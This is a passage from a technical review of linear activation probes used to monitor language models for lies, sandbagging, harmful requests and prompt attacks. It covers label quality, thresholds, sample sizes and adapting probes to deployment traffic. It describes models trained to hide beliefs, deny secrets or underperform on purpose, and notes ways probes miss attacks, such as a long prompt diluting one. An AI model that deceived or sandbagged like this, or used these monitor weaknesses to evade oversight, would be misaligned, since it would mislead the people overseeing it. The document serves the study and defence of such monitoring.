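Researchers can also retest a probe after deleting the text they suspect it relies on. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC for malicious prompts fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were deleted. A probe that had only lost its signal would score about 0.5, so the deletion must have reversed the ranking. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, removing passages that revealed sandbagging, sycophancy or bias lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale. But some of those passages were system prompts, and an instruction to underperform is real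 evidence of sandbagging, so a drop after deleting it does not show that the probe relied on an accidental cue.

A language model that reads the transcript is a much stronger text-only baseline. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI took part in a lie-detection contest that covered three model families and two datasets. The contest's baseline judge averaged an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.565 to 0.644 for three baseline probes. All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested ranked lies below honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The judge's lead does not show that the probes relied on wording, because the judge could check claims against its own knowledge, but it does suggest that a developer may not need a probe for lies that a reader can check.

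Random directions test whether the classes are so different that almost any direction would separate them. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the average over random directions is 0.5 on any dataset, and the useful figure is the spread. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, while trained probes reached 0.7 or more. This rules out that any direction would have worked, but the probes may still rely on surface cues, because one class came from a test of honesty and the other from a collection of real chats.

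Fomin tested a repair that removed information about which dataset a prompt came from, using random directions as a control. A classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Removing the 16 directions most useful for this lowered attack-detection accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some of the signal for attacks, which would make it hard to remove the dataset information without also harming attack detection.

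If both classes use the same words, a probe can't separate them just by recognising the wording of a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues give an example in which a model sees a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. In one version the hint points to the answer the model would have given anyway, and in the other the model follows it to a wrong answer. Both transcripts end with the same question about the hint's influence and the same inserted reply, "Yes.", which is true in the first and a lie in the second. The probe scored the lie higher than all 197 honest examples from that model. But the earlier text still differs, and the activations at "Yes." contain information about it, so the probe could be responding to the wrong answer or the misleading hint.

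*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses three datasets from Liars' Bench in which the transcript alone is not enough to determine whether a reply is a lie. Wording can still correlate with the label, as it does in the false denials of knowledge.

### Labels and beliefs

All these comparisons assume that the labels are right. Labels for lies are hard to verify because they depend on what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to deny a secret may have learned to produce the denial without believing the secret. Self-reports can also be false. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained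 to have, it said it had them 17.5 to 20% of the time.

The researchers trained 13 models based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. Some secretly believe that the user is a woman, or that the user is a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on mathematics questions asked in English, invent citations, or steer users away from harming animals. The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

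They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected behaviour outside the training examples, for instance by asking for a French translation in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Models with a gender secret acted on it in 60% of such cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. These checks make the labels more credible than most, but they cannot prove what a model believes in any one answer.

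Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models that were instructed or pressured to lie in a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's yes-or-no answer to a question about whether it has just lied. The last detector in the table uses no activations, only the probabilities that the model will answer "yes" or "no" to unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so chance is 0.5.

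| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If it also flagged 1% of honest answers here, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the lies. Its ranking, with an AUROC of 0.75, was poor but much better than chance, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy came from the threshold.

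Fine-tuning does not explain every failure. When the researchers put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it in, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still at chance, and its AUROC was 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85, so fine-tuning probably does explain its weakness on the trained versions.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that their selection of lies favours this method, because they kept only those visible in the reasoning. Any method of checking beliefs has a similar problem, since a lie can enter the test set only if the researchers can detect it.

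Wrong labels can make a good probe look bad. Suppose a share a of the examples labelled positive are really negative, a share b of those labelled negative are really positive, and the mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores. A probe with a true AUROC of A will then appear to have

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key behind one dataset from Liars' Bench. The checking model disagreed with 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of the labels on honest answers. If every disagreement were a reversed label, a perfect probe would score 0.765. That is the worst case, because the checking model also makes mistakes, and a model can lie about what it believes even when the answer key is wrong.

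Cleaning the labels can push scores the other way. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had GPT-5 review their candidate lies and remove borderline cases, and about a quarter of the labels changed. How much this flatters a probe depends on how common such cases are. Suppose a fifth of each class is borderline, and a probe ranks 98% of pairs correctly when both examples are clear, 85% when one is borderline and 55% when both are. Its AUROC on all the data is

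0.64 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.85 + 0.04 × 0.55 = 0.92.

Dropping the borderline examples raises it to 0.98 without any change to the probe.

Balancing the classes hides the effect of a low base rate. If a probe catches 43% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate, 98% of its flags are correct in a balanced test, but only 4% are correct when one example in a thousand is positive. For this reason, Luikham kept both a filtered, balanced version of the uninstructed deception data for training and testing probes and an unpruned version for measuring how often the model deceives.

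### Analysis choices and chance

The researcher behind the matrix suspected that its reversed scores came from format, because the role-playing responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging ones are structured answers to multiple-choice questions. To test this, the researcher replaced 912 sandbagging responses with one fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer. A probe for Llama-3.2-3B then scored both versions under two pooling rules:

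| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Someone who averaged over the whole response would conclude that format caused much of the reversal, while someone who used the last four tokens would conclude that the original format had been helping. Each pooling rule had its own probe, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pooling from the effect of training. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that was the reason for some responses' "deceptive" label, so more than the format changed. The experiment supports the claim that such results are fragile better than it supports any explanation of the reversal.

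Fomin found that detection also depended on which token the probe read. Moving the probe from the last token of the user's message to the last token before the model's reply raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on a set of email attacks from 71% to 29%.

A mistake in setting the threshold can also change a probe's results substantially. Cooney and colleagues found that the code released with the original Apollo probe set the threshold from individual token scores, although the probe judges a response by its average token score. With the threshold set from averages, the probe caught 73% of deceptive Roleplaying responses instead of 96%. The AUROC was unaffected.

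Rounding errors are too small to explain the failures in this field. A model's activations change slightly with the number of texts it processes at once and the precision of its arithmetic. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models and ran them under different settings. At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of the probes' decisions changed. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% did, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different words. Where the recorded tokens differed, 12.9% of decisions changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. AUROC changed by less than 0.001. The probes classified sentiment and spam, and decisions near a strict safety threshold may be less stable. Researchers who compare decisions on individual responses should still save the generated text and score the same copy each time.

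Small test sets are a larger source of error. If a probe catches 43% of 50 positives, the standard error is

√(0.43 × 0.57 / 50) = 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 29% to 57%, which would include the 55% that McKenzie and colleagues measured for their best language-model monitor. Halving the error would take 200 positives. Their own test was much larger overall, but one of its six datasets had only 43 positives.

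Even a very large test can give false confidence if it covers few datasets. Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUROC of 0.912. That interval describes the uncertainty from sampling more prompts from the same collections, so it does not predict the score on a new collection. In *Latent Undertow*, accuracy on left-out datasets had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points. With 29 datasets, the average is known to within about 5 points, but the result on the next dataset could easily be 25 points higher or lower.

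### Evidence that would decide between the views

The views lead to different predictions about what would repair a failing probe, and researchers could test these predictions on the same unseen data. They would have to finalize the probe, layer, pooling rule and threshold before looking at any target labels.

| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
| Removing one cue from the training data, without changing its size, restores most of the lost AUROC | Probes learn surface cues |
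| A direction chosen without target labels nearly matches target-trained probes on several new kinds of example with matched wording | A general signal exists and training misses it |
| The probe does well when the same texts are relabelled by the training definition | One label covers several properties |
| Error rates on labelled live traffic stay within limits set in advance | Varied data and probe design are good enough |
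| AUROC stays close to that of a target-trained probe while the false-positive or true-positive rate moves far from its target | Thresholds fail before rankings |

More than one of these could hold for the same probe. Kale and Vishwanath's experiment on prompt injection comes closest to the first test. Removing the cues sharply reduced false alarms in new applications but hardly improved the ranking. The models of Cooney and colleagues would suit the second test well, because their labels are based on checked beliefs. That test still needs a probe trained on labelled answers from those models, which would show how far above 0.75 a better direction could raise the AUROC.

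## How far a few deployment labels close the gap

A developer whose probe does badly on deployment traffic can label some of that traffic and use the labels to correct the probe. Harmful requests are rare, so the developer may find only a few dozen of them. A few dozen are usually too few to train a good probe from scratch, but they can be enough to correct one that already partly works.

### Why a few dozen labels cannot set thousands of weights

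Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by 3 standard deviations along one direction that the developer doesn't know, and all other directions contain only noise. The best possible AUROC is then 0.983. The developer labels n examples, half of each class, and uses the difference between the class means as the probe's weights. Each class mean has a variance of 2/n in every direction, so their difference has a variance of 4/n. If the developer has to set weights for k directions, these errors add up. The gap between the two classes' scores on new examples, in standard deviations, is about

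s = 3² / √(3² + 4k/n),

and the AUROC is Φ(s/√2):

| Weights to set (k) | 32 labels | 256 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 3,584 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

With 32 labels, errors in the weights have little effect when there are ten weights but overwhelm the signal when there are 3,584. The last row is too pessimistic for many tasks, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In Ying and colleagues' data, most of the variation was along fewer than 100 directions.

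Experiments also show that hard tasks need more than a few labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes from scratch on 20 base models, using between 32 and a million labels. Each dataset pairs texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and the same statement with one name swapped. With few labels, probes for true and false statements were close to chance on every Qwen2.5 model. One design, which reads every layer, needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score on the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), but only 240 on the largest (72 billion).

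Simpler probes need fewer labels. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe that reads every layer has 100,352 weights, while one that reads a single layer at the last token has 3,584. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the larger probe outperformed the simpler one only with more than about 9,100 labels.

The number of labels needed also depends on the task. On some public safety datasets, Wu and Wei found that a probe came close to its best score with 32 labels. In many such datasets, the label can be predicted from the words alone, so these scores may be a poor guide to how many labels a developer needs for real traffic.

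### From one free number to all the weights

A developer can get more out of a few labels by keeping most of the source-trained probe fixed. Write s(x) = w_S · x + b_S for that probe's score before the sigmoid function, and ℓ for the cross-entropy loss on one example. The methods below run from the one that changes least to the ones that change most:

| What the target labels set | New score, or quantity to minimise | Shift it can repair |
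|---|---|---|
| An offset c | s(x) + c | The base rate changes, or all scores move by the same amount |
| An offset and a scale a | a·s(x) + c | Scores also stretch or shrink, or the ranking reverses |
| k weights v on chosen directions U | v · (Uᵀx) + c | The same directions matter, but their relative importance changes |
| All weights w, with a penalty | (1/n) Σ ℓ over target data + λ\|w − w_S\|² | The best direction turns somewhat |
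| All weights w, from both datasets | Σ ℓ over source data + m Σ ℓ over target data | New topics or formats appear, but the source labels are still right |

**Offset.** If only the base rate changes, the developer can calculate the offset without labelling particular texts. For a base rate of π_S in the source data and π_T in the target data,

c = log(π_T / (1 − π_T)) − log(π_S / (1 − π_S)).

When the share of harmful prompts falls from half to one in a thousand, the offset is −6.9. Developers who fit an offset to a balanced target sample need to make the same correction before treating the probe's output as a probability in real traffic. Adding an offset affects which prompts the probe flags in the same way as resetting the threshold using harmless prompts, and it cannot change how the probe ranks prompts.

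**Offset and scale.** Neither an offset nor a positive scale changes the ranking, so with a single threshold, adding a positive scale to an offset has no benefit. The scale matters when the size of the score is used, for instance in a cascade that averages the probe's score with a language model's. A negative scale reverses the ranking. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, this would raise the Liars' Bench probe's AUROC from 0.12 to 0.88. Sixteen positives and 16 negatives are enough to detect such a strong reversal, because the AUROC of a random ranking would have a standard error of about 0.10. But the reversed probe would rank examples backwards on the kinds of lie that it used to detect.

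*Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the source data to find several orthogonal directions that predict the source labels, then uses a small target dataset to set a weight for each direction. In the earlier two-feature example, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.74 when the cue stopped carrying information. No offset or positive scale could raise it, but new weights for the two features could restore it to 0.92. However, *Project and Probe* cannot use a direction that the first step left out for not helping to predict the source labels. Yoo and Skapars's search over principal components also restricts the probe to a few directions, but it uses the target labels to choose them.

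The best number of activation directions for a probe to use depends on the number of labels. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to detect hallucinations, which are false or invented statements by a language model. A probe restricted to three directions did better than one that used the full activations when there were 200 labels or fewer, but worse when there were 500 or more.

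The fourth method lets every weight change but penalizes large changes. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a squared penalty for image classifiers. For a linear probe, setting the derivative to zero shows that the new weights equal the old ones plus a weighted sum of the target activations. With 32 target examples, the probe can therefore change in at most 32 directions and stays the same in all others.

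The developer also has to choose the strength of the penalty, λ. Suppose the right value of a weight typically differs from its source value by τ, and an estimate from n target labels has a variance of v/n. The best compromise gives the target estimate a share of

nτ² / (nτ² + v).

If τ = 0.1 and v = 1, this share is 24% with 32 labels, 72% with 256 and 95% with 2,000. The source weights thus help less as target labels accumulate, but they can still help with a few hundred. In practice the developer doesn't know τ and has to choose λ on held-out target labels, which is difficult when there are only 32 labels in total.

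The last method trains the probe on both datasets together, with m setting how much each target example counts relative to a source example. With 8,000 source examples and 32 target examples, the target data hardly matter at m = 1. At m = 250 the two datasets count equally, but the probe may then fit accidental features of the 32 target texts. The source labels must also be right for the new purpose. If the developer has changed the definition of deception, labels that follow the old definition will bias the probe toward it.

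A related result on AI agents suggests that methods with few parameters can work with very few labels. Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, predicted whether an agent would complete its task from tool results and measures of the model's uncertainty, without using activations. Their method mostly estimates simple quantities, such as the average uncertainty in successful and failed runs. When they moved it between household tasks in a simulated environment and software engineering, about 10 to 15 labelled runs were enough for it to beat the raw uncertainty scores, but unlabelled runs were not.

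### Last-layer retraining

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed keeping a network's features and refitting only its final linear layer when the network relies on misleading cues. The network may have learned the right features as well as the cues, so a small new dataset only has to change how the last layer weighs them. The method is easy to apply to a linear probe, which is itself a last layer.

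The new dataset has to be balanced across groups as well as classes. For the classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, this means collecting equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the retrained classifier could still rely on misleading cues.

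Labelling a random sample of deployment data may do little to stop a probe from relying on a cue. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in 95% of deployment data. Among 32 labelled examples, the two would disagree in only 1.6 on average, and there is a 19% chance that they would disagree in none. The developer could seek out and label more of these exceptions, but only after identifying the cue.

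### Fine-tuning the high-stakes probe

McKenzie and colleagues tested how much a small labelled sample helps an activation probe. They took the probe trained on synthetic messages and fine-tuned it for 20 more passes over a small sample of development examples from four of the test datasets. Half of the examples in the sample were high-stakes. For comparison, they trained another probe on the same sample alone. They repeated the training five times for each sample size.

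In a post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 deployment labels raised the probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 labels raised it above 0.97. The share of positive-negative pairs ranked incorrectly therefore fell by about a third with 32 labels and by about two thirds with 256. With 256 labels, the probe also beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

Training on synthetic data first helped most when target labels were scarce. Probes trained only on a small target sample did far worse than probes trained on synthetic data and then fine-tuned on target labels. The advantage shrank as the target sample grew, but it was still present at 256 labels.

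McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on the synthetic and target examples together, repeating each target example five times. This worked slightly worse than fine-tuning, possibly because the target examples had too little influence. With 32 target examples, the repeated examples made up only 2% of the training set.

These results are encouraging, but deployment would be harder. Each test used new examples from the same dataset as the target labels. As in the original tests, the classes were balanced, there were no ambiguous conversations, and the labels came from GPT-4o. The comparison with Llama-3.3-70B is also uneven, because the researchers did not fine-tune the language-model monitors on the same labels. The gain is in AUROC, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning would improve detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

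### What 500 labels left unrepaired

Results on hallucinations are much less encouraging. Lee and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B using one of three datasets (TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue or FaithDial), then used 500 labelled examples to adapt them to another. Unlike TruthfulQA, the other two datasets contain conversations.

| Source data | Target data | AUROC after 500 target labels | AUROC of a probe trained on the target dataset |
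|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| TruthfulQA | FaithDial | 0.679 | 0.931 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | TruthfulQA | 0.694 | 0.926 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | 0.641 | 0.931 |
| FaithDial | TruthfulQA | 0.716 | 0.926 |
| FaithDial | HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.742 | 0.936 |
| Mean | | 0.703 | 0.931 |

The adapted probes had only 47% of the target-trained probes' advantage over chance. Lee and colleagues plot the AUROC before adaptation but don't give the numbers, so the size of the gain from adaptation is unclear. They also give no results for probes trained on the 500 target labels alone, so the source data may not have helped.

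The source weights were probably a poor starting point. The direction from the average activation of factual answers to that of hallucinated ones differed greatly between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. The high-stakes probe, by contrast, already had an AUROC of 0.91 before it was trained on any target labels. The two studies also differ in the model, the property and the method of adaptation, so the contrast doesn't show that detecting hallucinations always takes more labels.

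Lee and colleagues think the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination. When they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the directions for the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85. They argue that features of the dataset, such as its prompt format, therefore cannot explain most of the difference between datasets. But both halves have the same format and source, so the test can't rule out that these features explain most of the difference.

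Labels can also come from the wrong kind of text. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction taken from ready-made TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained and tested on ready-made answers had scored 0.943. A developer who wants to monitor a model's own output should therefore be wary of spending a labelling budget on responses someone else wrote.

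### What the labels cost

Collecting 32 labeled examples can take a lot of work if half of them have to be harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer reading requests at random would have to label about 160,000 to find 16 harmful ones. At one minute each, that is more than 2,600 hours.

It is much cheaper to review only what the existing probe flags. If the probe has a true-positive rate of t and a false-positive rate of f, and the base rate is π, then finding M harmful requests takes about

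M × [1 + f(1 − π) / (tπ)]

labels. With 90% detection and a false-positive rate of 1%, this is about 3,600 labels for 32 harmful requests, or 60 hours at one minute each. To get that many flags, the probe would have to screen about 356,000 requests. If detection fell to 43% on the new traffic, the reviewer would need about 7,500 labels, because the false flags would keep coming at the same rate while the correct ones became rarer.

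However, reviewing only flagged requests never finds the kinds of harm that the probe misses. If the probe misses every attack written in Amharic, none of the 32 positives will be in Amharic, no matter how many flags the reviewer reads. Retraining on these labels can reduce false alarms, but it gives the probe no examples of the attacks it misses.

A text classifier can find some of the harmful requests that the probe misses, so a reviewer could label requests that either the probe or the classifier flags. Sampling unflagged requests at random would be very inefficient, because if 90% of harmful requests are flagged, only about one in 99,000 unflagged requests would be harmful.

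A language model could label all 320,000 requests, as GPT-4o labelled the data for the high-stakes probe. But if it wrongly marked one in a thousand harmless requests as harmful, it would produce about 320 false positives and at most 32 true positives, and a person would still have to check the flagged requests.

Harmless examples, by contrast, are easy to collect. At this base rate, a random sample of 1,750 requests contains 0.175 harmful ones on average, so a developer could label them all harmless with little risk. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much extra negatives help when positives are scarce. They trained probes on one to ten positives with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam emails and 340 for dishonest answers).

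For the five best probe designs, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference to AUROC. Their benefit was also unclear under distribution shift. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 3 percentage points. Harmless traffic from the deployment itself should be more useful than harmless traffic from elsewhere.

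When only the model has changed, developers can avoid most of this labelling by training a new probe on the stored texts. In 42 such tests, Duan found that retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Developers mainly need new labels when the traffic or the definition of harm changes.

### Active learning and synthetic positives

In active learning, the classifier helps choose which examples a person labels. A common rule is to pick the examples it is least certain about, on the assumption that their labels will change it most. *PromptAL* (2025) develops active learning for text classifiers with few labels. In one test, adding information from unlabelled texts brought the predictions of a classifier trained on 32 labelled examples closer to those of a fully trained one. This happened on all six datasets.

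No published study appears to have tested active learning on activation probes under distribution shift. Active learning usually selects examples that score near the threshold for labeling, but a probe can be confidently wrong. For example, a short attack diluted by a very long prompt can score far below the threshold, so it would never be selected. Choosing examples whose activations differ from the training data might find more failures, but many harmless requests will also differ from it.

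A developer can also write the missing positives or have a language model write them. Tyagi and Heimersheim started with one to ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o mini write more. Doubling the number of positives with these synthetic emails raised AUROC by 0.026 on average and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 10 percentage points. This helped about as much as having twice as many real examples.

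Performance fell when the researchers used synthetic emails to expand the set of positives to 10 or 20 times its original size, especially when they had started with very few real emails. They suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's writing style, and noticed that some of the generated emails were very similar. On text messages, a three- to fivefold expansion tended to help, while larger ones gave no consistent benefit.

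Synthetic positives are most attractive for harms that a developer can describe but hasn't yet seen. For example, a developer worried about attacks in Amharic could translate known attacks instead of waiting for real ones. Synthetic positives don't help with harms that no one has thought of. Spam is an easy test because any good language model can write realistic spam, but a model may be much worse at writing realistic examples of its own deception.

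### An experiment on how many labels are enough

Thirty-two labels produced a useful gain for a probe that already worked well, but a large gap remained after 500 labels when the source and target directions were nearly unrelated. These results don't establish how many labels a probe generally needs. To find out what determines that number, researchers would have to compare the same methods across several shifts of different sizes.

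Wu and Wei's datasets would be a good place to start. Three of them use the same kinds of harmful and harmless requests. One presents the requests by themselves, one wraps them in jailbreaks, and one hides them in emails, web pages or tool results. Each has up to a million labels. Researchers could train a probe on the plain requests and adapt it to the other two formats, with no request appearing in both the training and test data. Adding datasets with different kinds of lies would test shifts in what the label means.

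For each shift, the researchers would draw samples of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to about 1,000 target labels, and apply all five methods to each sample. They would also train a probe on the target sample alone, to measure how many target labels the source data can replace. If an adapted probe with 32 labels matched a target-only probe with 500, for instance, the source data would have replaced 468 labels. They would need to repeat each draw many times, because results from 32 labels depend heavily on which 32 are drawn. They would also have to choose penalties and other settings using only the labels in the sample.

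The test should measure detection at a 1% false-positive rate as well as AUROC. About 400 harmful test examples would be enough to estimate a detection rate near 43% to within 5 percentage points. The researchers should also compare balanced samples with samples drawn only from what the source-trained probe flags, and test both on attacks that the probe originally missed. Most developers would have the resources to collect only the second kind of sample, and its value for finding new kinds of harm is unknown.

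## How far a probe can be adapted without labels

A developer with no labelled deployment data usually has a lot of unlabelled traffic and, after a model update, copies of both the old and the new model. Several methods use these to adapt a probe. Each relies on an assumption about how the labels relate to the activations, because unlabelled activations alone don't determine the labels.

### Why every method needs an assumption

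Two deployments could receive exactly the same prompts but have opposite labels, so that every prompt that is harmful in one is harmless in the other. A method that uses only source data and unlabelled target activations gets the same input in both cases, so it must produce the same probe. If that probe has an AUROC of 0.9 in the first deployment, it has an AUROC of 0.1 in the second, so no such method can guarantee an AUROC above 0.5 in both.

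Real labels rarely flip completely, but milder versions of the problem are common. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, a developer can determine a classifier's accuracy on the target data only if the available data are consistent with exactly one target label distribution P(y|x). The paper also shows that two standard assumptions can fit the same data but imply different target accuracies.

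To put numbers on their example, suppose harmless source prompts have probe scores around −1 and harmful ones around +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classes are equally large, and the threshold is 0. In the target data, 90% of the scores follow the lower curve and 10% follow the upper one. The developer sees only this mixture, and either of these explanations fits it exactly:

| Assumption | Target prompts that are harmful | Flags that are correct |
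|---|---|---|
| Each class has the same scores as before (label shift) | 10% | 37% |
| Each score carries the same chance of harm as before (covariate shift) | 28% | 77% |

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that a developer can't verify such assumptions without target labels. The choice has to come from knowledge of how the data changed. These are the main methods and what each one takes for granted:

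| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | P(y\|x) is the same in both datasets, and the source data cover the target data |
| Base-rate correction | Only the share of positives has changed |
| Re-centring activations | Every activation has moved by the same amount, and the mix of classes is the same |
| Realignment after an update | Only the model has changed, and a simple map can undo the change |
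| Directions built without target data | The property looks the same in the target data as in the examples that produced the direction |

The same limit applies to checking whether an adaptation worked. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on source data. They then use the share of target examples below that threshold to estimate the error rate on target data. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, the method works only if errors on target data still come with low confidence. If a very long prompt diluted an attack and the probe confidently gave it a low score, the method would count that score as correct.

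### Importance weighting

Importance weighting retrains the probe on the source data but gives more weight to examples that resemble the target data. The weight of an activation x is the density ratio

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

where p_S and p_T are the densities of source and target activations. If an activation is three times as common in the target data as in the source data, its example counts three times. When P(y|x) is the same in both datasets, the weighted average loss on source data has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on target data:

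∫ p_S(x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p_T(x) · ℓ(x) dx,

where ℓ(x) is the expected loss at x. The developer can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell source activations from target ones. With equally large samples, an activation that this classifier assigns to the target with probability q has a weight of q/(1 − q).

The weights come at a cost, because a few examples can end up dominating the training. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

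ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) of 100 equally weighted examples is 100. If one example has a weight of 99 and the others have a weight of 1, the ESS is 198²/9,900, or about 4. For large samples, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives the effective share of the sample as ESS/N ≈ 1/E[w²], where the weights w average 1. If source and target activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means a distance δ apart, this share is e^(−δ²), which is 37% at a distance of 1, 1.8% at 2 and 0.01% at 3.

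Activations make the problem worse because many small differences add up. Suppose the target data differ from the source data by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 3,584 independent directions. Then δ² is 35.8. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate estimates require about e^D examples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here D is δ²/2, or 17.9, so the developer would need about 60 million labelled source examples.

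Weighting on only a few directions keeps the effective sample size high. With the same small shift in ten directions, it is 90% of the full sample. But this requires the stronger assumption that the chance of harm, given an activation's values along those ten directions, is the same in both datasets, whatever has changed in the other directions.

A larger sample doesn't help when part of the target data has no counterpart in the source data. If a probe was trained only on chat messages, the density ratio for a clinical note has a zero in the denominator, and there are no labelled clinical notes to give more weight to. The classifier that estimates the ratio would separate the two datasets almost perfectly and give the largest weights to a few odd chat messages that resemble clinical notes.

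Weighting examples by the density ratio can also have little effect even when the source and target data overlap well. If a probe can separate the source data perfectly, as many can, large enough parameters w make the loss on every example almost zero, however the examples are weighted. The density ratio then matters only because training penalizes large w.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that an unchanged P(y|x) is not enough to guarantee that adaptation succeeds. Two tasks can be indistinguishable from the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one and badly harms it in the other. They also show that a guarantee requires both similar activations in the two datasets and a classifier of the chosen type that does well on both. For linear probes, the second requirement means that a single direction must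 work on both source and target data. Researchers who believe in a general signal hope to find such a direction.

### Base-rate correction

If only the share of positives has changed, the probe needs just an offset equal to the change in log-odds. When the share of harmful prompts falls from 50% in the source data to 0.01% in deployment, this is

log(0.0001/0.9999) − log(0.5/0.5) = −9.2.

If the probe gives a prompt a 99% chance of harm, the log-odds are 4.6. The correction lowers them to −4.6, which is a chance of about 1%. A prompt would need to start at 99.99% to end at 50%.

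To apply this correction, the developer has to know the new base rate. Garg and colleagues point to several ways of estimating it from unlabelled data. One, by Lipton and colleagues, relies on the fact that the share of prompts flagged depends on the base rate. If the probe has a true-positive rate of t and a false-positive rate of f, and a share π of prompts are harmful, it flags a share

q = πt + (1 − π)f, so π = (q − f) / (t − f).

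The developer measures t and f on labelled source data and q on traffic. Another method, by Saerens and colleagues, starts with a guess for π and adjusts the probe's probability for each prompt to fit it. The average of the adjusted probabilities becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. The method uses the full range of scores, but the probe's probabilities must be accurate on source data.

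Both methods work poorly when positives are rare. If the true base rate is 0.01%, a probe with t = 90% and f = 1% flags about 10,090 of a million prompts, of which 90 are harmful. The number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, so the standard error of the estimated base rate is about as large as the base rate itself.

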